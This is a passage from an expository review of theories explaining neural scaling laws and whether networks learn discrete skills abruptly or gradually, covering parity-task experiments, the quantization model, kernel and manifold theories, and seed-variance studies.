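Competition can delay a skill without making it harder to learn. To test for real dependence, Liu and colleagues gave a network three equally common parity tasks. The first used bits 1 and 2, the second used bits 3 and 4, and the third used all four. The network began to learn the third task right after finishing the first two. When the third task used four unrelated bits instead, the network took much longer to learn it. The two versions of the third task are equally hard on their own, so the network must have made some use of the first two tasks when learning the original version.

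Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, found a much stronger effect. They changed multitask sparse parity so that several control bits can be 1 at once, and the answer is then the parity of all the corresponding task bits. The main experiment used 64 task bits and four simple subtasks of four bits each, so the composite task, with all four control bits set to 1, was a parity of 16 bits. There are about 635,000 ways to choose 4 bits from 64, and about 490 trillion ways to choose 16.

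They trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the four simple subtasks and the composite. Of these, 27 learned the composite within two billion examples, most of them within 200 million. They then trained 40 networks on the composite alone, and none learned it within two billion examples. The composite made up every example in the second experiment but only a fifth in the first, so if learning time depended only on how often a skill is used, the networks in the second experiment should have learned it sooner.

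The first hidden layer probably computes the four simple parities and the second combines them, so the network never has to find all 16 bits at once and the last step is only as hard as learning a parity of four bits. Networks with a single hidden layer, which cannot stack the computation this way, learned the composite in 19 of 40 runs and took much longer. They still did better than networks trained on the composite alone, so the simple subtasks must also help in some other way.

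The experiment was designed to find out when developers can train a model that is good at only one thing. If a valuable skill depends on simpler skills that its own domain rarely exercises, training on that domain alone may fail, and the developer would need much broader data. This might partly explain why the best models for mathematics and programming are also general models. However, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark call their task "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad collection of text.

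A developer could instead train a general model and remove what the narrow one does not need, but skills that build on one another in an orderly way may still share parts of the network. The same researchers tried this on networks that had learned two separate composites. When they removed as many neurons as they could while keeping one composite, a little retraining often brought back part of the other, because the two shared neurons. Extra training with a penalty that drives whole neurons to zero separated the two composites better. Cutting down a billion-parameter language model and retraining it on Python code took less data than training a small model from scratch. After enough retraining, though, removing parts at random worked about as well as removing the parts that had seemed least relevant to Python.

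### Competence at combinations

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, ask how soon a model becomes competent at combinations of skills once it has the individual skills. They assume the scaling law rather than explain it. In their theory, understanding a piece of text requires k skills, drawn at random from a long list, and multiple-choice questions test whether the model has understood the text. Competence at a skill is the share of questions the model answers correctly on texts that require it. This share can take any value from 0 to 1, so the theory does not treat a skill as something a network either has or lacks.

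The main result comes from joining texts in pairs. If each text requires k random skills, a joined text requires 2k, or k random pairs of skills. A model is also about twice as likely to make a mistake on a joined text. A larger model with half the excess loss therefore makes mistakes on joined texts about as often as the smaller model did on single ones. So the theory guarantees the same competence for pairs of skills in the larger model as it does for single skills in the smaller one. By the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, ten times the parameters and data roughly halves the excess loss, so pairs should reach the old level of single skills after one tenfold increase, and sets of four after two.

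With 10,000 skills there are over 400 trillion possible sets of four, far more than the passages in any training set. A model competent at even a tenth of these sets must be combining skills that it never saw together. The result depends on the assumptions that text mixes skills at random and that the questions closely track the excess loss. It does not describe training, so it cannot explain why one skill comes before another or why models fail to learn the 16-bit parity without its parts.

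### Frequency and difficulty in one formula

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, combine use frequency and dependence. Suppose quantum q has use frequency p_q, and each example that needs it moves the network towards it by s_q on average. With learning rate η, one update then makes progress of about η·p_q·s_q. If the network needs total progress d_q to acquire the quantum, this takes d_q/(η·p_q·s_q) updates. They call the ratio d_q/s_q the conditional complexity, κ_q, because it depends on what the network has already learned. The acquisition time is then

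T_q ∝ κ_q / p_q

One example is a network that learns to compute x^8. Learning this directly may be very hard, but a network that can already square a number only has to do so three times in a row. If κ_q is the same for every quantum, the formula reduces to the learning times of the quantization model. If κ_q varies, the network next acquires the quantum with the largest p_q/κ_q among those whose prerequisites it already has.

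The κ_q in this formula is hard to measure independently, so a theorist could choose its values after the fact to fit any learning order. The formula needs testing on tasks of known difficulty.

In the simplest test, a network learned 64 parity tasks of two bits each, with frequencies proportional to 1/rank. As in multitask sparse parity, sharp drops on individual tasks produced a smooth average. The rank correlation between frequency and acquisition time was −0.80, where −1 would mean that the network learned the tasks exactly from most to least frequent and 0 would mean no relation. Four reruns with new starting weights or a new assignment of frequencies gave weaker correlations, from −0.63 to −0.77. Frequency is a good but imperfect guide to the order of learning, even when the tasks look equally hard. The test can't distinguish this theory from the Domino model, because when frequency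 p is proportional to 1/rank, a learning time proportional to 1/p is also proportional to rank.

To study skills that depend on other skills, the researchers arranged parity tasks in trees. The root task is an ordinary parity. Every other task combines its parent's answer with a parity of its own using NAND, which gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. In a tree structure with 60 tasks, learning time was almost exactly proportional to 1/p, and each additional level multiplied it by only about 1.14. Depth therefore slowed learning mildly but was not a strict barrier.

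The order could even reverse. In two-level trees, the experimenters varied how often the composed task (the child) appeared relative to its parent.

| Frequency of child relative to parent | Cases in which the network learned the child first |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0 of 96 |
| 2 times | 7 of 96 |
| 5 times | 73 of 96 |

Minniti and colleagues interpret the last row as a shortcut, in which the network learns the composed task directly instead of building it from the parent. The order of learning alone does not prove this, because a network could compute the parent's parity internally from the child's examples before it answers the parent task correctly.

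The formula accounts for both this result and that of the 16-bit parity, though the two look very different. A child here involves only two small parities, so its κ_q is modest even without the parent, and a higher frequency can make up for it. Learning a 16-bit parity directly is so hard that no frequency is high enough. What a skill builds on should therefore determine the order of learning only when learning the skill directly is much harder.

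Another experiment used tasks that need two quanta. Each task was the NAND of its own parity and a parity shared with other tasks. A network that can compute only one input to a NAND can determine the answer when that input is 0, which is half the time, and must guess otherwise, so its expected loss is half a bit. On the task the researchers highlighted, the loss fell to about this level early and stayed there for thousands of training steps, then dropped to near zero as the network learned the shared parity. Performance on a single task can thus improve in several stages. This was one run, and the stages do not establish that the network computes the answer from the two parities.

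### A power law from a tree of skills

The quantization model assumes that use frequencies follow a power law. Minniti and colleagues suggest this may be because specialised skills are both rarer and more numerous than basic ones. Suppose each skill leads to two more specialised ones, each needed 2.3 times less often than its parent. Ranking all the skills by frequency then gives a power law with α + 1 = log 2.3 / log 2, or about 1.2. Trees with different branching would also work, as long as the growth in the number of skills and the fall in their frequency stay in a fixed relation. The theory replaces an assumption about frequencies with one about how skills branch, which nobody has measured in language.

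They also allow later quanta to need more parameters or more examples. If the k-th quantum takes a number of parameters proportional to k^δ, α_N becomes α/(1+δ). If the number of examples it needs grows as k^ε, α_D becomes α/(1+α+ε). When δ and ε are both zero, these are the quantization model's exponents. With α = 0.5, for example, raising δ from 0 to 0.5 lowers α_N from 0.5 to 0.33.

The researchers checked the exponents for constant costs by training networks on trees built to have a known α. The parameter test used 504 tasks and ten network widths. The data test used 4,088 tasks and a single training run for each α.

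| α built into the task | α_N fitted (predicted: α) | α_D predicted | α_D fitted | Earlier half only | Later half only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.203 | 0.167 | 0.183 | 0.188 | 0.107 |
| 0.25 | 0.259 | 0.200 | 0.253 | 0.284 | 0.153 |
| 0.34 | 0.320 | 0.253 | 0.288 | 0.434 | 0.116 |

The fitted parameter exponents are impressively close to the predictions, within 1.4, 3.5 and 5.7 percent, though the researchers chose which checkpoints to use for the third value after some runs became unstable. The data exponents are off by 9.9, 26.7 and 13.7 percent. A larger problem, which these averages obscure, is that the data runs do not show a stable power law. Their curves flatten so much that the earlier and later halves of the same run give very different exponents, which differ by almost a factor of four for α = 0.34.

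### Quanta recovered from a small transformer

In the tree experiments, the researchers knew the parts in advance. To see whether they could find quanta without this knowledge, Minniti and colleagues trained a small transformer to write numbers in English, such as "three hundred forty six" for 346. The model had about 29,000 parameters and learned from 300 numbers of up to six digits.

They measured how much each stretch of training helped each prediction, then looked for groups of predictions that improved at the same times. Predictions could not partly belong to a group. This produced 13 candidate quanta. They then built a second model from 13 units, each switching on for its own kind of prediction, and fitted it to reproduce the transformer's internal computations at 200 points in training.

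The recovered model has 36 percent as many parameters as the transformer. Given the correct words so far, it predicted the same next word as the transformer 84.7 percent of the time. Because small disagreements add up over the words of a number, the recovered model wrote only 45.7 percent of unseen numbers entirely correctly, compared with 70.3 percent for the transformer. Many of its components had a simple description, such as being active after the word "hundred". Candidate quanta that appeared later in training tended to be rarer and to involve more of the network, as the theory predicts. However, the size of a change to the network is only a rough proxy for κ_q.

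The on-or-off restriction also reduced how much the groups could explain. The 13 groups accounted for 45 to 53 percent of the pattern of improvement in each layer on held-out predictions, compared with 75 to 79 percent for a decomposition with the same number of parts that could use graded and negative values. Much of the transformer's learning therefore did not fit neatly into discrete units, even though the task had a short list of explicit rules.

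The recovered model had no clear unit for zeros inside a number, as in 3002, and the transformer made its worst errors on such numbers. The researchers wrote out the naming rules as a program of 20 quanta, trained a model with that structure, and used that model's internal values as extra training targets for an ordinary transformer. Accuracy on whole numbers rose from 84.9 to 94.7 percent. This shows that a list of skills can help teach a network, but it isn't evidence that networks find the same list on their own.

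Minniti and colleagues did not test their theory on natural language or on a large language model. They also note that parity may suit the theory unusually well, because a network may have to learn a parity as a whole, while complex skills might develop gradually from many partly learned routines.

### The order of learning in language models

The best evidence about the order in which real language models learn skills comes from Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, forming a plural or naming a country's capital, and 38 composite tasks that chain simple ones together. In one composite task, the model has to give the "-ing" form of a verb in capitals, so "run" becomes "RUNNING". They tested publicly available training checkpoints of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They counted a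 task as having emerged at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed a fixed threshold, which was 80 percent in the main comparison.

Models learned the skills in a similar order, even when they came from different developers and had trained on different data. Copying came first, then simple changes to text, then word forms, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge. Multi-step arithmetic was among the last. The rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. The study describes nine models, which would give 36 pairs, but it reports 45. That number matches the published correlations, which include a tenth model, Pythia-2.8B. Leaving it out raises the average only to 0.82.

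In 54 of the 76 cases counted, or 71 percent, the composite emerged no earlier than any of its components. This includes ties, so the share of composites that came strictly later may be lower. In 19 cases the composite came before one component, and in 3 it came before both. All 3 involved the task of giving the first letter of a text.

The agreement between models depends on the fixed threshold. When Liu, Sun and colleagues instead counted a task as learned once a model reached 50 or 80 percent of its own best accuracy on it, the average correlation fell to about 0.5. They argue that this relative measure is misleading because a weak model can reach half of a very low maximum early without being able to do the task. The objection is fair, but a fixed threshold also places every task that a model never masters at the end of the list, so some of the agreement may only show that the same tasks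 are hard for every model.

The study also tested whether a model's internal activity reveals which tasks it learns in similar ways. For each task, the researchers averaged the model's activations while it answered correctly. They predicted the learning curve of a held-out composite from the curves of tasks with similar averages. The predictions had a mean R² between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model, where 1 means the predicted curve has exactly the right shape. The typical error grew in every model when they used only simple tasks, so composites have something in common that their components lack. The method fills in a missing curve from other curves over the same period and does not forecast later training.

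These results support a shared order of learning and are consistent with skills building on one another, but they do not establish that a network has to learn the components first. Suppose a model forms "-ing" words and capitalises correctly 90 percent of the time each. If the errors are independent, it gets both right 81 percent of the time. The composite therefore passes an 80 percent threshold only when its components are near 90 percent, even if all three have improved steadily from the start. Showing dependence takes an intervention, such as removing the simple tasks from the training data, which is what made the parity experiments informative.

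The study also cannot show whether the skills appeared abruptly, because it used about 20 checkpoints per model, spaced tens of billions of training tokens apart in the longer runs. The rise in the use of context that Olsson and colleagues linked to induction heads took only about 2.5 billion tokens. A change of that kind would begin and end between two checkpoints, and could look the same as a steady improvement over 20 billion tokens.

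## The view that learning is gradual and needs no discrete skills

Those checkpoints are too far apart to rule out a simpler possibility, that a language model improves slightly at almost everything throughout training. Several theories derive a power law from gradual improvement. In some of them the exponent comes from the data, and in others it comes from the network.

### Approximating a smooth function

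Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, treat a network as approximating a smooth function. Suppose the function has d inputs, each between 0 and 1. A learner divides the input space into cubes with sides of length s and uses a simple rule inside each one. It needs s^(−d) cubes, so if the number of parameters N is proportional to the number of cubes, s is proportional to N^(−1/d).

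The simplest rule is a constant. A smooth function changes little over a short distance, so the error inside a cube is at most proportional to s. A rule that also matches the function's slope does better, with an error proportional to s². The mean squared error squares this again, so

L ∝ s⁴ ∝ N^(−4/d)

The 4 in the exponent applies to many networks because they compute piecewise linear functions. Excess cross-entropy loss has the same exponent because it grows as the square of the error in the predicted probabilities when that error is small.

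With d = 8, α_N is 4/8, or 0.5. Halving the side of every cube cuts the loss by a factor of 16 but requires 2^8 = 256 times as many parameters. With d = 2, the same improvement requires four times as many.

The theory assumes that the data lie near a surface, called the data manifold, that has far fewer dimensions than the raw input, and d is the dimension of this surface. For instance, even small photographs of one object from different angles and in different light have thousands of pixel values, but they vary in only a few ways. A network that maps its inputs onto the surface only has to approximate a function there. If d counted every pixel value, the exponent would be almost zero.

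To test the formula, Sharma and Kaplan had to measure d without using the scaling law. They recorded a trained network's final-layer activations for many inputs and compared each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The second neighbour is typically 2^(1/d) times as far away as the first, which is 1.41 times for d = 2 but only 1.008 times for d = 90. The method becomes unreliable above about 20 dimensions.

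Networks that learned to imitate random "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs followed the formula closely, and so did a small image classifier. In a more demanding test, networks learned the sum of a function of three inputs and a function of six other inputs. The exponent matched that of the six-input function alone, as the theory predicts if a network approximates the two functions separately.

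The theory fits language much less well. The α_N of 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues measured implies a dimension d of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan found at least 90 dimensions in a language model with 117 million parameters. These numbers don't contradict the theory, because it allows an exponent larger than 4/d when the function has a special structure, but any exponent above 0.044 would also have been consistent with it. Hoffmann and colleagues subtracted the loss floor and found an exponent of 0.34, which widens the gap because it implies only about 12 dimensions.

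The theory offers a reason why scaling laws continue for so long. If d is 53, multiplying the parameters by 100,000 makes each cube only about 20 percent narrower. The problem looks much the same at both resolutions, so there is little reason for the curve to bend between them.

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) applies the same reasoning to data. With D examples spread over the surface, the distance from a new input to the nearest example shrinks as D^(−1/d), so α_D is also about 4/d. In one experiment, merging the 100 classes of an image dataset into broader categories had no visible effect on α_D, whereas adding noise to images had a strong one. The exponent therefore seems to depend more on the structure of the inputs than on how many categories the network must tell apart. This is only weak evidence against discrete skills, because a network that separates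 animals from vehicles may need many of the same skills as one that separates cats from trucks.

### Eigenmodes in place of skills

A second gradual account comes from kernel regression, a method that predicts the answer for a new input by combining the answers to the training examples. A fixed measure of similarity, the kernel, determines how much each example counts. Extremely wide networks with suitable starting weights train in almost the same way, so theorists can calculate their learning curves.

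The kernel and the data distribution together define a list of functions called eigenmodes, each with a positive number called its eigenvalue. Any function the learner might need to learn is a weighted sum of these eigenmodes. If the inputs are points on a circle and similarity depends only on distance, the eigenmodes are waves around the circle, and smoother waves usually have larger eigenvalues.

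Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, split the expected error into one term per eigenmode and showed that additional data reduce the error fastest, in percentage terms, on modes with large eigenvalues. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, derived the result more simply. Without noise, and apart from a factor common to all modes, the error is

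E ∝ Σ v_i² (1 − L_i)², where L_i = λ_i / (λ_i + κ)

Here v_i is the amount of mode i in the target function, λ_i is the mode's eigenvalue, and L_i is the share of the mode that the learner recovers on average. The threshold κ falls as the number of examples grows. If the learner fits its training data exactly, the L_i add up to the number of examples. With a fixed number of examples, the learner can therefore recover more of one mode only by recovering less of others, and each new example raises the total by one.

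This is very close to the mathematics of the quantization model. If L_i were 1 for the first n modes and 0 for the rest, the error would be the sum of v_i² over the modes beyond n. If v_i² falls as i^(−(α+1)), this is the same tail sum as in that model and is proportional to n^(−α). Bahri and colleagues showed that eigenvalues falling in this way give a power law in both parameters and data. They also connected the exponent to the dimension d of the data manifold. A smooth kernel's eigenvalues on the manifold must fall at a minimum rate that depends on d, and kernels whose eigenvalues fall at exactly this rate have an exponent proportional to 1/d.

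The two theories differ on how much data learning takes. Every example gives a kernel learner some information about every mode, so D examples teach it roughly D modes, and α_D equals α_N. In the quantization model, an example helps only with the skill it uses, so learning takes more data. With α = 0.5, cutting the excess loss tenfold takes 100 times as much data for a kernel learner and 1,000 times as much in the quantization model.

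The two accounts also differ in how suddenly learning happens. For a mode to go from 9 to 91 percent learned, κ must fall by a factor of 100, which takes about 22 times as much data if the eigenvalues fall as i^(−1.5). In the quantization model, by contrast, a network acquires a skill at a single threshold.

The most important difference for understanding what networks are is that an eigenmode need not be a skill. For example, an eigenmode can be a wave around a circle, which contributes to the prediction at almost every point, and no input depends on it alone. A quantum, by contrast, matters only for a small share of the data. A sum over eigenmodes can therefore have the same form as a sum over skills even if none of its terms describes an ability that a person would recognise.

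Kernel learners can also produce sudden drops in error, so a staircase in the loss does not prove that a model learns discrete skills. In an experiment with 20-dimensional inputs, Bordelon and colleagues found that the error fell sharply near 20 examples and again near 210. Many eigenmodes shared the same eigenvalue, so the learner acquired them at about the same time.

Their theory accurately predicted the error of wide networks on artificial data and on 8,000 images of handwritten digits. It is less convincing for language models, because a kernel's eigenmodes are fixed before training while language models learn their own features. Simon and colleagues also used their framework to show that a broad class of kernels has great difficulty learning parity, which ordinary networks learn in the multitask sparse parity task.

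### Width, depth and training time

The manifold and kernel theories trace the exponent to the data. Yizhou Liu, in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, instead traces it mainly to the architecture of language models. The essay combines the results of three papers into one formula:

L = c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + c_τ/τ^(1/3) + L_0

The width m is the number of values a model uses to represent each token at each layer, and ℓ is the number of layers. The time τ counts training steps, weighted by the learning rate, and L_0 is the loss floor.

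The width term comes from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap and interfere. For random directions in m dimensions, the average squared overlap is 1/m, so doubling the width halves it. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) found that this interference gives a power law for many kinds of data in a toy model that stores and reads out features but does no processing in between. In real language models, the average overlap between token representations kept falling with width, as predicted.

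Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) attribute the depth term to averaging. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, they found that most layers of a language model make similar small updates to its internal state. If the layers' errors are partly independent, adding layers reduces the total error just as averaging more measurements would, and the squared error falls as 1/ℓ. They rejected the idea that each layer handles its own level of abstraction, though groups of layers might still do different jobs. They could not rule out other mechanisms with the same exponent. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) notes that the earlier paper doesn't explain why the layers are similar. It also cites a rival theory, for models with a simplified form of attention, that derives depth scaling from a power law in the data.

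The time term comes from the last step of a language model, the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities. To predict a token with near certainty, the model must make that token's score much larger than all the others. As it gets closer to certainty, the gradient weakens, so each further training step helps less. According to Liu, this alone makes the loss fall as τ^(−1/3) when only a few tokens are plausible, as is usual in text, so the explanation doesn't require some skills to be rarer than others.

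Liu tested the formula on about 200 of the lowest-loss training runs in data reconstructed from the study by Hoffmann and colleagues. Liu let the exponents vary freely.

| Part of the loss that falls with | Predicted exponent | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 1 | 0.98 ± 0.08 |
| Depth | 1 | 1.2 ± 0.3 |
| Data, standing in for training time | 0.33 | 0.30 ± 0.01 |

Checkpoints from another family of models, for which τ was available, also gave a time exponent of about one third. A language model has roughly 12m²ℓ parameters, so if width and depth grow in proportion, the width and depth terms both fall as N^(−1/3). This exponent is close to the measured α_N of 0.34.

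The width result is impressive. The depth result is less impressive because its uncertainty is large and the theory originally allowed an exponent of either 1 or 3, depending on how the layers work together. The data exponent differs from the predicted one third by more than its stated error. Liu attributes this gap to data being only an approximate substitute for training time. A good fit also doesn't establish that superposition and averaging cause the terms assigned to them.

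Superposition still involves discrete features, which could be skills, but it differs from the quantization model in the effect of scale. In the quantization model, a larger network has skills that a smaller one lacks, whereas in Liu's account both networks can represent the same features and the larger one does so with less interference.

### Exponents from the statistics of text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, calculate α_D from how quickly two quantities fall in text. They approximate the correlation between tokens as n^(−β), where n is the distance between them, and the uncertainty about the next token as n^(−γ), where n is the number of preceding tokens the reader has seen.

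A training set of D tokens contains chance correlations of a size proportional to D^(−1/2). A network can learn from a distant token only if the real correlation is stronger than this noise. Setting n^(−β) equal to D^(−1/2) gives the longest usable context, which grows as D^(1/(2β)). If the network quickly learns to use everything within that range, the loss is the uncertainty that remains when it knows that many tokens, and therefore

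α_D = γ/(2β)

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, β is 0.88 and γ is 0.325, so the predicted α_D is 0.185. Ten times as much data should make the usable context 3.7 times as long and lower the loss by about 35 percent. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, β is 0.94, γ is 0.265 and the predicted α_D is 0.141.

Networks trained from scratch on each collection followed the predicted slopes over the range tested. A stricter test also supported the theory. The curves of loss against data look quite different for different context lengths, but they fell approximately onto a single curve when Cagnetta and colleagues rescaled them using only β and γ.

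The prediction uses no number fitted to the scaling law, and neither the manifold theory nor the quantization model has produced such a prediction for language. It still depends on trained networks, because counting phrases cannot measure the uncertainty that remains after a long context. Cagnetta and colleagues instead estimated γ from the losses of their best-trained models. Several architectures gave consistent values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. The tests covered usable contexts of only a few tens of tokens, far less than the 100,000 or more that current models accept. The rescaling did not subtract a loss floor, so the exponents are not directly comparable with the 0.28 that Hoffmann and colleagues measured for data.

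This derivation contains a sequence of thresholds but no skills. The amount of data needed to use a token at distance n grows as n^(2β), so in TinyStories doubling the distance takes about 3.4 times as much data. A network might cross each threshold by gradually adjusting what it already does or by acquiring a new mechanism, and the theory works either way.

Neural scaling laws may not require a power law in the data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026), cited by Cagnetta and colleagues, reports power-law scaling on artificial data with no explicit power-law structure, such as random walks on graphs. If a power law in the data is unnecessary, a scaling law alone is poor evidence that a task contains a Zipf-distributed list of skills.

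### One surface or many clusters

*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) proposes a model of data that contains both the smooth surface and the list of skills. In this model, all possible inputs are points on a high-dimensional grid, and two neighbouring points are linked if the same function gives the right answer at both. A chain of linked points forms a cluster, and a network that has learned a cluster's function can generalise across it. Brill assumes that each pair of neighbours is linked at random with the same probability p. The sizes of the clusters then follow from percolation theory, which studies such random clusters.

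If p is well above a critical value, one giant cluster contains most of the linked points. Learning then means approximating one function on one surface, as Sharma and Kaplan describe. At the critical value, clusters come in every size, and the size of the k-th largest is proportional to k^(−2). Each cluster acts as a quantum, and the sizes follow the quantization model's frequency law with α = 1. Brill thus derives the power law that Michaud and colleagues assumed.

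A network learns each of these quanta gradually, by approximating a function on a cluster that is a surface with about four dimensions. A limited number of parameters is best spread over many clusters, with the most going to the largest. The loss depends mainly on how many clusters the network has reached if the functions are easy to approximate, and mainly on how finely it approximates the functions on the largest clusters if they are hard. A network that computes piecewise linear functions falls on the boundary between the two cases.

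Nothing in the model forces p towards its critical value. Brill suggests that p is near this value because people choose datasets that networks can learn. If p were far below it, the data would be almost random and a network could only memorise them. If p were far above it, the giant cluster would have so many dimensions that learning would be extremely slow. This explanation is plausible, but Brill left the search for such clusters in real data to later work.

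At the critical value, the model predicts an α_D of 0.5 for a learner that makes the best possible use of its data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a lower value for language models, 0.28, and a later reanalysis of their data gave 0.37. Brill takes the gap as a sign that more efficient learning may be possible, but there would also be a gap if the model described language wrongly. Brill tested the predictions on simulated clusters, not on neural networks or text, using a simple algorithm that predicts from the nearest known example and is given each point's cluster. The results matched the predictions, which supports the mathematics but not the claim that natural data have this structure.

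### Observations that would separate the views

All of these theories are consistent with a smooth average loss and with faster early progress on whatever contributes most to that loss. They differ more in their predictions about exponents.

| Theory | Predicted exponents | What determines them |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization model | α_D = α_N/(1 + α_N) | Use frequencies of skills |
| Manifold and kernel theories | α_D = α_N | Dimension of the data or eigenvalues of the kernel |
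| Superposition and averaging | α_N and α_D both about 1/3 | Architecture and the softmax function |
| Language statistics | α_D = γ/(2β), no prediction for α_N | Correlations and uncertainty in text |

If α_N is 0.34, the quantization model predicts an α_D of 0.25 and the manifold theory predicts 0.34. The difference is small enough that the choice of fitting method could hide it.

A more direct test would be to train one architecture on several artificial languages that differ only in how often each skill is useful. The exponent should change if the quantization model is right and stay near one third if Liu is right. The two text collections that Cagnetta and colleagues used gave different exponents, which seems to count against a universal value. However, their networks were limited by the amount of data, while Liu's prediction concerns networks that see fresh data throughout and are limited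 by training time.

Closely spaced checkpoints from a single run could show whether the loss on individual tokens drops suddenly or declines slowly. Averaging over runs would obscure any sudden drops. Even Hutter's learner, which acquires each feature from one example, appears to improve gradually when averaged over many training sets, because that example arrives at a different time in each.

Experimenters could also remove parts of a network. If each skill has its own small mechanism, removing a mechanism should destroy one ability and leave most others intact. If layers mainly average out one another's errors, removing a layer should make almost every prediction slightly worse. Comparing networks of different sizes could distinguish the quantization model from superposition, by showing whether larger networks have features that smaller ones lack or have the same features with less interference.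 Finding separate features inside a network would not distinguish them, since both are compatible with many features.

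## Whether individual skills are learned abruptly

In 2023, Michaud and colleagues compared the loss on individual tokens across models of different sizes instead of across checkpoints from one run. They used seven Pythia models, which the research group EleutherAI had trained on about 300 billion tokens of text. The models have from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. The researchers recorded each model's loss on each of about 10 million tokens of held-out text.

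In the simplest version of the quantization model, the loss on a token stays level as models grow, drops once when a model is large enough to have the right quantum, and then stays level again. Some tokens behaved this way, but on most tokens the loss improved at several model sizes.

The distribution of losses doesn't fit the simplest version either. In multitask sparse parity, a partly trained network has a loss near 0 on the subtasks it has learned and near 0.69 nats, the loss of a coin flip, on the rest, so a histogram of its losses has two peaks. The histogram for the Pythia models doesn't have these two peaks. Losses near zero are by far the most common, and larger models have more of them, but they add little to the average loss. Most of the average comes from tokens with losses of about 3.5 to 7 nats, where the model gave the correct token a probability between roughly 1 in 30 and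 1 in 1,000.

The missing second peak is only weak evidence against discrete skills. In the model, every quantum lowers the loss from the same b to the same a, a simplification made for convenience. In real text, one skill might narrow a thousand candidate words to twenty, and another might determine the word completely. A mix of many such skills would produce a broad spread of losses even if the network learned each one in a single jump.

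### Tokens that depend on several skills

Michaud and colleagues explain the tokens whose loss falls gradually with a distinction from genetics, where one gene causes a monogenic trait such as cystic fibrosis and many genes contribute to a polygenic trait. They call a token monogenic if its prediction depends on one quantum and polygenic if it depends on several. Predicting "Canberra" after "the capital of Australia is", for example, might use one quantum for place names in general, another for Australian cities and a third for the fact itself. If models learn these quanta at different sizes, the loss on this token falls in several small steps.

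However, this explanation can fit almost any curve. Seven models leave six gaps between neighbouring sizes, so six steps of suitable heights can reproduce any falling curve exactly. The explanation can also fit a rising curve, because a new skill can make some predictions worse, as induction heads do for the first "Mrs Potter". These curves alone therefore cannot falsify the claim that most tokens are polygenic. Michaud and colleagues themselves wrote that it might be more parsimonious to treat scaling as a smooth process than to assume that most tasks are highly polygenic.

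The apparently monogenic tokens are not secure evidence of abrupt learning either. Neighbouring models differ in size by a factor of about 2.6 on average, so a drop in loss from one model to the next could be a gradual improvement over that range. Searching for sharp drops also selects tokens that show them by chance. If luck produces a sharp-looking drop on only one token in 10,000, a search through 10 million tokens will still find 1,000 of them.

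Geneticists know that height depends on discrete genes because they can identify the genes separately. They could not have inferred this from the smooth distribution of heights. The quanta hypothesis needs similar independent evidence. It makes further predictions that could fail. Loss should fall at the same time on tokens that use the same quantum. If researchers train the same model many times, each run should either have a given quantum or lack it. The loss on a polygenic token should separate into steps, each shared with other tokens.

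### Repeating the training run

Michaud and colleagues suggested in 2023 that training networks of each size with several random seeds would help separate real jumps from noise. A random seed sets a network's starting weights and often the order of its training data, so two runs with the same size and data but different seeds differ only by chance.

Michaud reported a check of this kind in an essay of 12 January 2026, *On neural scaling and the quanta hypothesis*. The check covered tokens on which the original models' loss appeared to drop sharply. On many of these tokens, other seeds of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model had made partial progress. If learning were all or nothing, those seeds should have had either the high loss or the low one. The result counts against the best candidates for monogenic tokens, but it doesn't rule out discrete skills, since a token with partial progress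 might depend on two quanta, only one of which that run had learned.

Training hundreds of seeds at each model size would give a much better answer, because it would show the distribution of losses on a token. Suppose the average loss on a token is 3 nats. Half of the runs might have a loss near 5 and half near 1, which would mean that each run either has the skill or lacks it. Or all of them might be near 3, which would mean that every run has partly learned it. If the average falls to 2.2 nats in a larger model, either the share of runs with the skill has risen to 70 percent or every run has improved a little. Michaud and colleagues had proposed to examine the average over seeds, which is the same in both cases. Ten seeds are too few to distinguish these cases reliably. If one run in ten has learned a skill, a sample of ten will contain no such run 35 percent of the time.

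Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) did this for small transformers in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, but nobody has done it for the tokens of a large language model. In their main experiment, networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, in a format that made the task somewhat easier, and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. The researchers trained networks of various widths and depths from hundreds of seeds.

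At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, and so did the average accuracy of those runs. But the most common result jumped from failure to success at a particular size. A researcher who trained one network per size would probably see that jump and conclude that the ability requires a network of that size. In a related counting task, performance jumped suddenly with scale for some seeds and improved almost linearly for others.

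There was also a real threshold at a much smaller size. One-layer networks always failed on the longer numbers, however wide the networks were, even though they added numbers of the training lengths perfectly. Successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers. So a network needs some minimum capacity to learn the skill, and above that minimum, whether it learns the skill depends partly on chance. In the quantization model, by contrast, size alone determines which skills a network has.

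The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer, so they did not come from scoring answers as right or wrong.

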